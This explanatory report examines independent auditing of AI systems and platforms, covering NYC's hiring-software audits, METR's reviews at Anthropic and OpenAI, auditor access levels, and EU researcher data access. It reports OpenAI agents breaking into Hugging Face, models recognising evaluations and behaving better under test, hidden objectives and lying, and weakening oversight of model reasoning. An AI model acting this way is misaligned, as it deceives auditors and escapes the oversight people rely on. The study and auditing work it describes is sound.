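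New York City's Local Law 144 concerns AI more directly. An employer that uses software to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have a "bias audit" completed no more than a year before using it, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The vendor can sell the software without an audit, so this is not a pre-market audit. The auditor calculates how often the software favours each racial group and sex compared with the most favoured group. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The employer must publish the result. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, but ordinary discrimination law still applies.

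The auditor must not have helped develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in it, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. A more basic problem in practice was that few audits could be found. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers and 155 student investigators, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The study could not establish how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't "substantially assist" a decision and therefore needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check this from a website. The audits also measure only one kind of bias and cover only race and sex.

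The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. They found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised the city's checks of the bias audits. The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

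So few audits are public in New York that the case offers little evidence on whether paid AI auditors lie. It does show that independence is of little use if companies can decide for themselves whether they need an audit. The problem was milder in Gujarat, where around three factories in ten filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for that. Some of these factories claimed to be exempt. The Illinois law is less vulnerable because it covers AI developers based on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than the meaning of "substantially assist".

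### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models up to 15 July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, including that the company's models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

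The nonprofit METR reviewed this section in October, after the models were in use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

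METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

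A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written these reviews. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Generalising from this case is still risky, because readers never see a review that a company vetoes. Where companies have such a veto, the published reviews could all be honest and still give too favourable a picture overall.

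Anthropic has since changed the arrangement, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. According to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of its risk analyses. Anthropic can still remove confidential information from what METR publishes.

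Critics doubt that this makes METR independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

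METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so the main concern is friendship and continued access, which the earlier calculation leaves out. Psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because the same audit firms became much more honest when their incentives changed. METR's published criticisms are also evidence against the claim that its social ties have captured it. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic admits METR voluntarily, and a check that a company can end whenever it likes is least reliable when the company has something serious to hide.

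### Designs for independence

#### Assignment and pooled funding

A regulator could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. In the earlier example, honesty would then no longer cost the auditor €2.4 million. The auditor might still hope to sell the developer other services, so assignment works best alongside a ban on such sales, like the one in Article 37. The regulator could also misuse its power, for instance by sending a lenient auditor to a politically favoured company. Random assignment reduces this danger, but it needs a reasonably large group of qualified auditors. If only three organisations can assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons, a developer will soon know all of them, and each will have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A new auditor also needs time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more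 than one year in such cases.

Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This adds little if companies can still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still attract more work. The fund must also set a sensible fee. Gujarat's standard fee was reasonable because factories of the same type needed similar measurements, but auditing one AI developer could take ten times as much work as auditing another. A flat fee would then encourage auditors to do too little at the most complicated companies, which may also be the most dangerous.

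#### Rotation

Rotation requires a company to change auditors after a fixed period. It reduces the profit an auditor can expect from keeping a client, and it brings in someone who may notice what the last auditor overlooked. But Gujarat had a three-year limit when its auditors were falsifying 29% of readings. A firm known for leniency could lose one factory as a client and gain another. Rotation also wastes experience, which is a problem in a field with so few experts. It seems useful mainly as an addition to assignment.

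#### Re-checks

Re-checks make a false report more likely to be discovered. If a second team re-examines 20% of audits and finds an overlooked fault half the time, the chance of discovery is 10%, which is enough to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting in the earlier example. With ten developers audited yearly, the second team would do two re-checks a year, so the cost should be manageable.

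A re-check needs something definite to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that much of the talk about auditing AI is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to re-checking an overall verdict such as "low risk", but it matters less for narrower questions. A developer could keep a copy of the exact model the auditor tested, and a second team could repeat the tests, read the same safety logs and see whether the first team had missed any incidents.

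#### Liability

The law could also make auditors pay damages when their negligence contributes to harm. This would increase what a negligent auditor could lose, but only up to what it and its insurer can pay. Auditors might also avoid risky developers or write opinions too cautious to be useful. Liability can be hard to predict, too. In the lawsuits over PIP, Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect its licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes and rely on the threat of losing their licence. A similar threat did not deter Gujarat's auditors before the trial, probably because the regulator rarely checked their reports. An AI regulator might also hesitate to close an auditor if there were only three or four competent ones. When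 Andersen collapsed, the number of global accounting firms able to audit the largest companies fell from five to four.

#### A national clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, oversee their work and assign them to audits. AI companies that choose to join would pay fees to fund the system. The clearinghouse could organise the pre-deployment testing the Federation wants, but developers would need a separate legal duty to wait for the results.

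The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, and that private auditors under public oversight could do some of the technical work instead. But the same political pressure could affect a federal clearinghouse, especially when it decides which auditors to accredit.

The larger weakness is that payment would be voluntary. If a few large developers paid most of the fees, they could threaten to leave when they disliked the auditors' reports, and the clearinghouse would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor with one big client. A company that expected a bad report might never join. Congress could avoid both problems by making the fees and audits compulsory for every developer above a certain size, as Gujarat did for its factories.

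## What auditors may see and publish

Even an auditor that is financially independent of a developer relies on it for evidence, because the developer holds the model, the records of how people use it and the results of its own tests. The developer usually also wants a say in what the auditor publishes.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send questions to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access also shows some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and the calculations that lead to an answer. An auditor with white-box access can often also train a copy of the model further, such as to test how easily its safeguards can be removed.

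Suppose an auditor is examining Tansy, the health chatbot that sometimes recommends an adult's dose of fever medicine for a small child. With black-box access, the auditor could ask for doses for children of different ages. With grey-box access, the auditor might find that Tansy gave the right dose but assigned the adult's dose almost as high a probability, so a slightly different question could produce the wrong answer. With white-box access, the auditor might find out whether the child's age affects the model's calculations. But the Vienna company probably could not grant white-box access, because it only pays to use an American developer's model and may not have the weights.

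Auditors also need evidence from outside the model. Documents explain how the developer trained and tested it, logs record what it did in use, and interviews with staff can reveal doubts that nobody wrote down. Time and computing power limit how much of this an auditor can study. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

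In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model will miss rare failures and cannot tell why the model answered as it did. Much of the debate since then has been about how much access auditors should have to a model's internals. Jacob Charnock and colleagues took a broader view in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). Their classification covers black-box, grey-box and white-box access, the information evaluators get about training data and safety, and the time they have. An evaluator with the full weights and three days could easily learn less than one with ordinary access and two months.

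Some evidence supports Casper's position. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. The experiment does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because the unsuccessful team had neither.

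### How much access is enough

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the most detailed test of how much auditors need, measures how much an audit improves with more access to the model, more queries and more computing power. The "auditor" in these experiments was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers to judge new ones.

A neural network processes information in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues first gave the probe only the model's output, then the numerical scores behind it, and then one hidden layer after another, starting with the one closest to the output. They also varied the number of queries and the probe's size, measured in parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and ran each combination 64 times.

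| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access, up to one hidden layer |

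#### Fairness

Each classifier made yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups, and the probe estimated the difference between the groups' rates of "yes". A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The difference depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the necessary information. New York City's bias audits of hiring software, which also compare rates between groups, would probably gain little from white-box access.

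#### Manipulated answers

In this task, a dishonest developer reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent, as if the auditor had asked about a rejected loan applicant and received the decision on a similar applicant whom the model had accepted. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

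A probe given only yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the numerical score behind the decision added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05, so full access brought the average to only about 0.69. Queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference. Inventing a whole set of internal calculations that matches the auditor's question is much harder for a developer than changing a "no" to a "yes".

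#### Lies

The last task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four language models whose weights are public. The model received an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

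The hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 transcripts.

Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between resources, or how much of one can replace another. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding one layer therefore helped slightly more than using 30 times as many transcripts. A developer that refused to reveal any hidden layers could offer more transcripts instead, and the auditor would lose little accuracy. The probe scored highest, 0.98, with one layer and 3,000 transcripts.

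Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. If a regulator set the required access based on tests of Gemma, auditors of a model like Mistral would have too little access.

The probe also did much worse on kinds of lies it had not learned from. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probe did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral, and seeing hidden layers made it slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues think the extra detail probably let the probe learn peculiarities of its training examples instead of general signs of lying. This is a serious problem for real audits because an auditor does not know in advance how a model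 might lie.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and none of the language models was a frontier model. Many of the results are the best of 64 runs, so a typical auditor with the same resources would do worse, although one with a better method might do better. The experiments also did not give the probe access to weights or training data, which the auditors in the hidden-objective experiment had. The results are still a good reason to set access according to what an audit is supposed to find. Requiring white-box access for every audit would expose developers' secrets for little benefit in some cases, but if the law guaranteed only black-box access, some kinds of cheating would be almost undetectable.

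### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI voluntarily let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. This was an inquiry after an incident, not a pre-market or periodic audit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

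They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. METR had recently published its own standard for such inquiries and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions:

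- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed

OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned remedies would work. They also did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

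The access was generous in some respects. The researchers read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not query the main model involved, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. At first they received about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not get the nearly 1,200 records from a broader search until their third visit.

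METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found errors in the agents' analysis. They did not catch the agents lying, but doubted they would have noticed. An auditor with more time, or another company's model, could have checked more of this work.

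The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the text. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings.

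These terms are weak compared with those in older industries. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence and publish its own conclusions even if the airline objects. METR had neither power. The questions it could not investigate, particularly about safeguards and remedies, are among those a regulator would most want answered. Still, the published report includes details of the incident that are embarrassing for OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied more data than it had planned. A voluntary investigation on restrictive terms was more useful than none, but it is a poor model for a legal duty.

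### Secrets, security and privacy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic treats details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and points out that other details of its safety work could help malicious users. AI companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to their competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Every extra copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

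Even black-box access involves some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary queries to infer how a model is built, extract text from its training data, copy its abilities and get around its safeguards. Anyone with an account can try this, so an auditor's queries add little to the risk. Giving an auditor access to weights and training records adds more, because few people outside the company see them.

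Sharing logs with an auditor raises a privacy problem even if the developer trusts the auditor, because the information belongs partly to the developer's customers. Tansy's logs would contain parents' descriptions of sick children. The auditor might not need to read them. It could write a search for conversations in which Tansy recommended more than a safe dose, have the company run it, and receive only the number of matches and a few examples without names. The auditor would then need a way to check that the company had run the search honestly.

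#### Secure rooms and staged access

In a secure room, auditors examine sensitive material on the developer's premises and computers and leave with only their notes. Illinois lets developers insist on a similar arrangement for documents in its yearly audit. Secure rooms make copying difficult, though auditors can still remember what they saw. They can also let the developer see which files auditors open or which tests they run. In its own evaluations, the European Commission can partly prevent this by requiring the developer to switch off logging.

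Under staged access, an auditor starts with less sensitive material and gets more only if that proves insufficient. EU notified bodies, for example, may see a trained model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. Goyal and colleagues' results support this approach for fairness, where an auditor could often stop at the first stage. They support it less for detecting deliberate manipulation, because a developer that successfully swapped its answers would leave the auditor with no reason to ask for more. Staged access should therefore include some deeper checks at random, and someone other than the developer should decide when the auditor may go further.

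#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access as its employees. Six METR employees joined Anthropic in October 2026, and Anthropic gave them company equipment, workspace and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026).

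The main advantage of these arrangements is that evaluators can see how a company makes decisions instead of reading its account afterwards. They may also notice a problem before a release. But their work is not a pre-market audit unless the company has to wait for their approval, and none of the arrangements is known to require that.

Companies and evaluators have discussed two precautions against leaks, according to Reuters. A company's employees could watch evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Observers might make other employees less willing to speak frankly. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder to notice that one developer lacks a safeguard its rivals have, and would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. A waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor seems less damaging, although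 it would not prevent leaks before then.

Critics want stronger guarantees. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to admit outsiders, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter that set conditions for embedding evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded evaluator's work is particularly hard to repeat because almost nobody else can see the same evidence. A few embedded evaluators could help the larger number of outside auditors by giving them specific claims to test, such as how often a particular safeguard fails.

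### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

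According to Stan, the two people said that this lasted until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms knew its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

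Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information. How much this limits METR depends on what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

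For example, an evaluator might conclude that a developer's next model will probably be able to design a dangerous virus, because the developer plans to train it with five times as much computing power. Competitors could use that figure, so the developer has a legitimate reason to remove it. But without the figure, readers cannot tell whether the conclusion is reasonable. If the developer could also remove the conclusion because it hints at the figure, it could use redaction to block the evaluator's findings.

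METR's statements about redactions reduce this danger. If the evaluator is free to write that the company removed something important, readers know that the report is incomplete, and the company has a reason to cut less. But readers cannot tell from the statement alone whether the missing evidence was reassuring or alarming.

A regulator could settle disputes over redactions if it saw the full report, as it would under the FRONTIER Act but not under the Illinois law. In Illinois, perhaps only the company and its auditor could tell whether a redaction was justified. The federal approach seems clearly better on this point, provided officials have the expertise to judge what is really secret and are willing to overrule a large company.

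### Models that suspect a test

Full publication does not help if the evidence is misleading. An auditor who tests a model's behaviour assumes that the model behaves roughly the same way in ordinary use. Volkswagen deliberately broke the same assumption about its diesel cars, using software that recognised emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone designing it to.

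In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that large language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Goyal and colleagues cite that paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, among their reasons for studying manipulated audits.

Suppose a model would break its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never does so when it detects signs of a test. If it detects such signs in 90% of an auditor's tests, only the other 10% show how it behaves in real tasks. The auditor would see violations in 0.5% of tests, or one in 200, when the true rate is 10 in 200. Running more tests would only make the wrong estimate more precise, so the auditor could not make up for limited access that way.

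A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave as it would have anyway, so suspicion alone does not show that its behaviour changed. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it might also behave well there, because it can't distinguish the two. To check whether suspicion affects its behaviour, an auditor would have to compare test results with logs of real use, or vary how strongly the model suspects a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

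Auditors can often detect a model's suspicion by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this may become less reliable. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in pre-release tests that several of the properties this review relies on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In May, AISI researchers had already warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts, that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective action.

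White-box access may also let an auditor find signs in a model's internal calculations that it suspects it is being tested, even if the model does not write about it. The lie-detection results are a reason for caution, because probes trained on one kind of deception often failed to detect another. Realistic tests also help, but the most realistic ones use real tasks from the developer's logs, which again raises the problem of customers' privacy.

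Compliance audits are less exposed to this weakness. An Illinois auditor can check from documents and interviews whether a developer ran the tests it promised, regardless of whether the model detected that it was being tested. But if the developer's framework allows a release whenever the model behaves well in those tests, the auditor could correctly report full compliance even if the tests reveal little about how the model will behave after release.

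## Access for outside researchers

Unlike most auditors, an outside researcher does not work for the company, chooses the question, and publishes the findings. For example, a researcher could study whether the health chatbot Tansy gives worse advice to parents who write imperfect German, which an auditor might never think to check. But a researcher cannot certify that Tansy complies with the law.

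Researchers can study a company's data or test its product from outside. EU law gives them a right to data from the largest online services. Neither the EU nor the United States gives them a general right to test a chatbot against its maker's wishes.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which also need yearly audits under Article 37. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from these services. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as posts anyone can read. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain data that is not public.

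Both routes are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Vetted researchers may also study whether a company's measures against these risks work.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the detailed rules for non-public data. Its examples of what researchers may request include records of what users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests a company ran before launching a feature. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also request data that the catalogue omits. This matters because outsiders often do not know what a company records.

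### Who qualifies and who decides

An applicant for non-public data must meet seven conditions:

- belong to a university or other research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- request only the data and time period that the research needs
- study systemic risks or the measures against them
- promise to publish the results free of charge

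Researchers do not have to be based in the EU. The rules for access to public data are looser, and nonprofits that are not research organisations can also qualify.

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that helps to enforce the Act. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. This is often the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

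The coordinator has 80 working days to decide and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which states what data the company must provide, how, and by when. For sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on a controlled computer system without taking a copy away.

A company can object to a reasoned request only if it does not have access to the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. Under the delegated act, commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

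### One application from request to data

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes its authors' failed application for TikTok data. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for non-public data such as the posts users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

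The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion. The Irish regulator made the decision under Irish law, though the team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply. It rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because the team had not met five of the seven conditions.

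One reason was that the researchers had not proved they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The authority also wanted more evidence of their independence and data security, a better justification for the data and period requested, and a clearer account of what they could publish without exposing personal information.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before the regulators had published guidance. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, and their security plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders. If this team could not satisfy the regulator, a less experienced one would probably struggle too. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

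Under the amended text in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), applicants in Ireland have 14 days to ask for a review of a refusal.

If the regulator had approved the application, TikTok would have had 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator another 15 days to answer. TikTok could then have asked for mediation within five working days, at its own expense. The regulator can decline, but if it takes part, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start mediation, and at most 40 more to reach an agreement. If they fail, the regulator's decision stands. A company that thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data may need to appeal separately under Irish law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

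Without any extension or lawsuit, the process would take up to 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or almost eight months. The company would then have to provide the data and the documents needed to understand it, such as explanations of each field. It could not restrict how researchers store the data or which standard software they use, unless the reasoned request included those restrictions.

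### Results of the first year

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access.

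By mid-September there was still no approval. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said regulators questioned applicants over several rounds before considering approval. Researchers also have to apply separately for each platform they want to compare.

Earlier in September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) gave a contrary account in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of algorithms, was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. They may have been thinking of the request that AlgorithmWatch made in October 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it asked how many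 people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. AlgorithmWatch had made an earlier request, about chatbots and the European elections, in February 2024, 20 months before the procedure came into operation.

If Weller is right, the vetted route had produced no studies by September 2026. Later applicants may do better because they have guidance and examples. But a delay of a year or more matters a great deal for research on elections, or on AI products that may have changed before the data arrives.

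The public route has given researchers more access, although approval rates vary widely between companies. According to Bruns, TikTok has approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X has rejected about three quarters.

### The case against X

The Commission enforces Article 40 against the companies. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), €40 million of that was for obstructing access to public data. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and used its terms of service to ban them from collecting public data themselves.

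The decision also clarified the law for other platforms. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban scraping, the automated collection of public data.

*X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) recounts that X's first proposed remedies were inadequate. The Commission accepted a revised plan in mid-July 2026. X promised free access, faster and fairer screening, and terms that do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national coordinators, had considered the plan insufficient, particularly its audit provisions. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must observe (European Commission, *Commission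 accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027. An independent auditor must then check the changes, and X must follow any recommendations. This is a single audit after a breach. X has meanwhile asked the EU courts to overturn the fine, and the US government plans to join the case on X's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

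The Commission has also accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome.

Researchers have sometimes gone to court themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International public data about the German election. X challenged the order, and the dispute continued after the election.

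### What official data leaves out

Researchers who get access may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri created accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and recorded everything the platforms showed them. They then tried to retrieve the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's official research tools.

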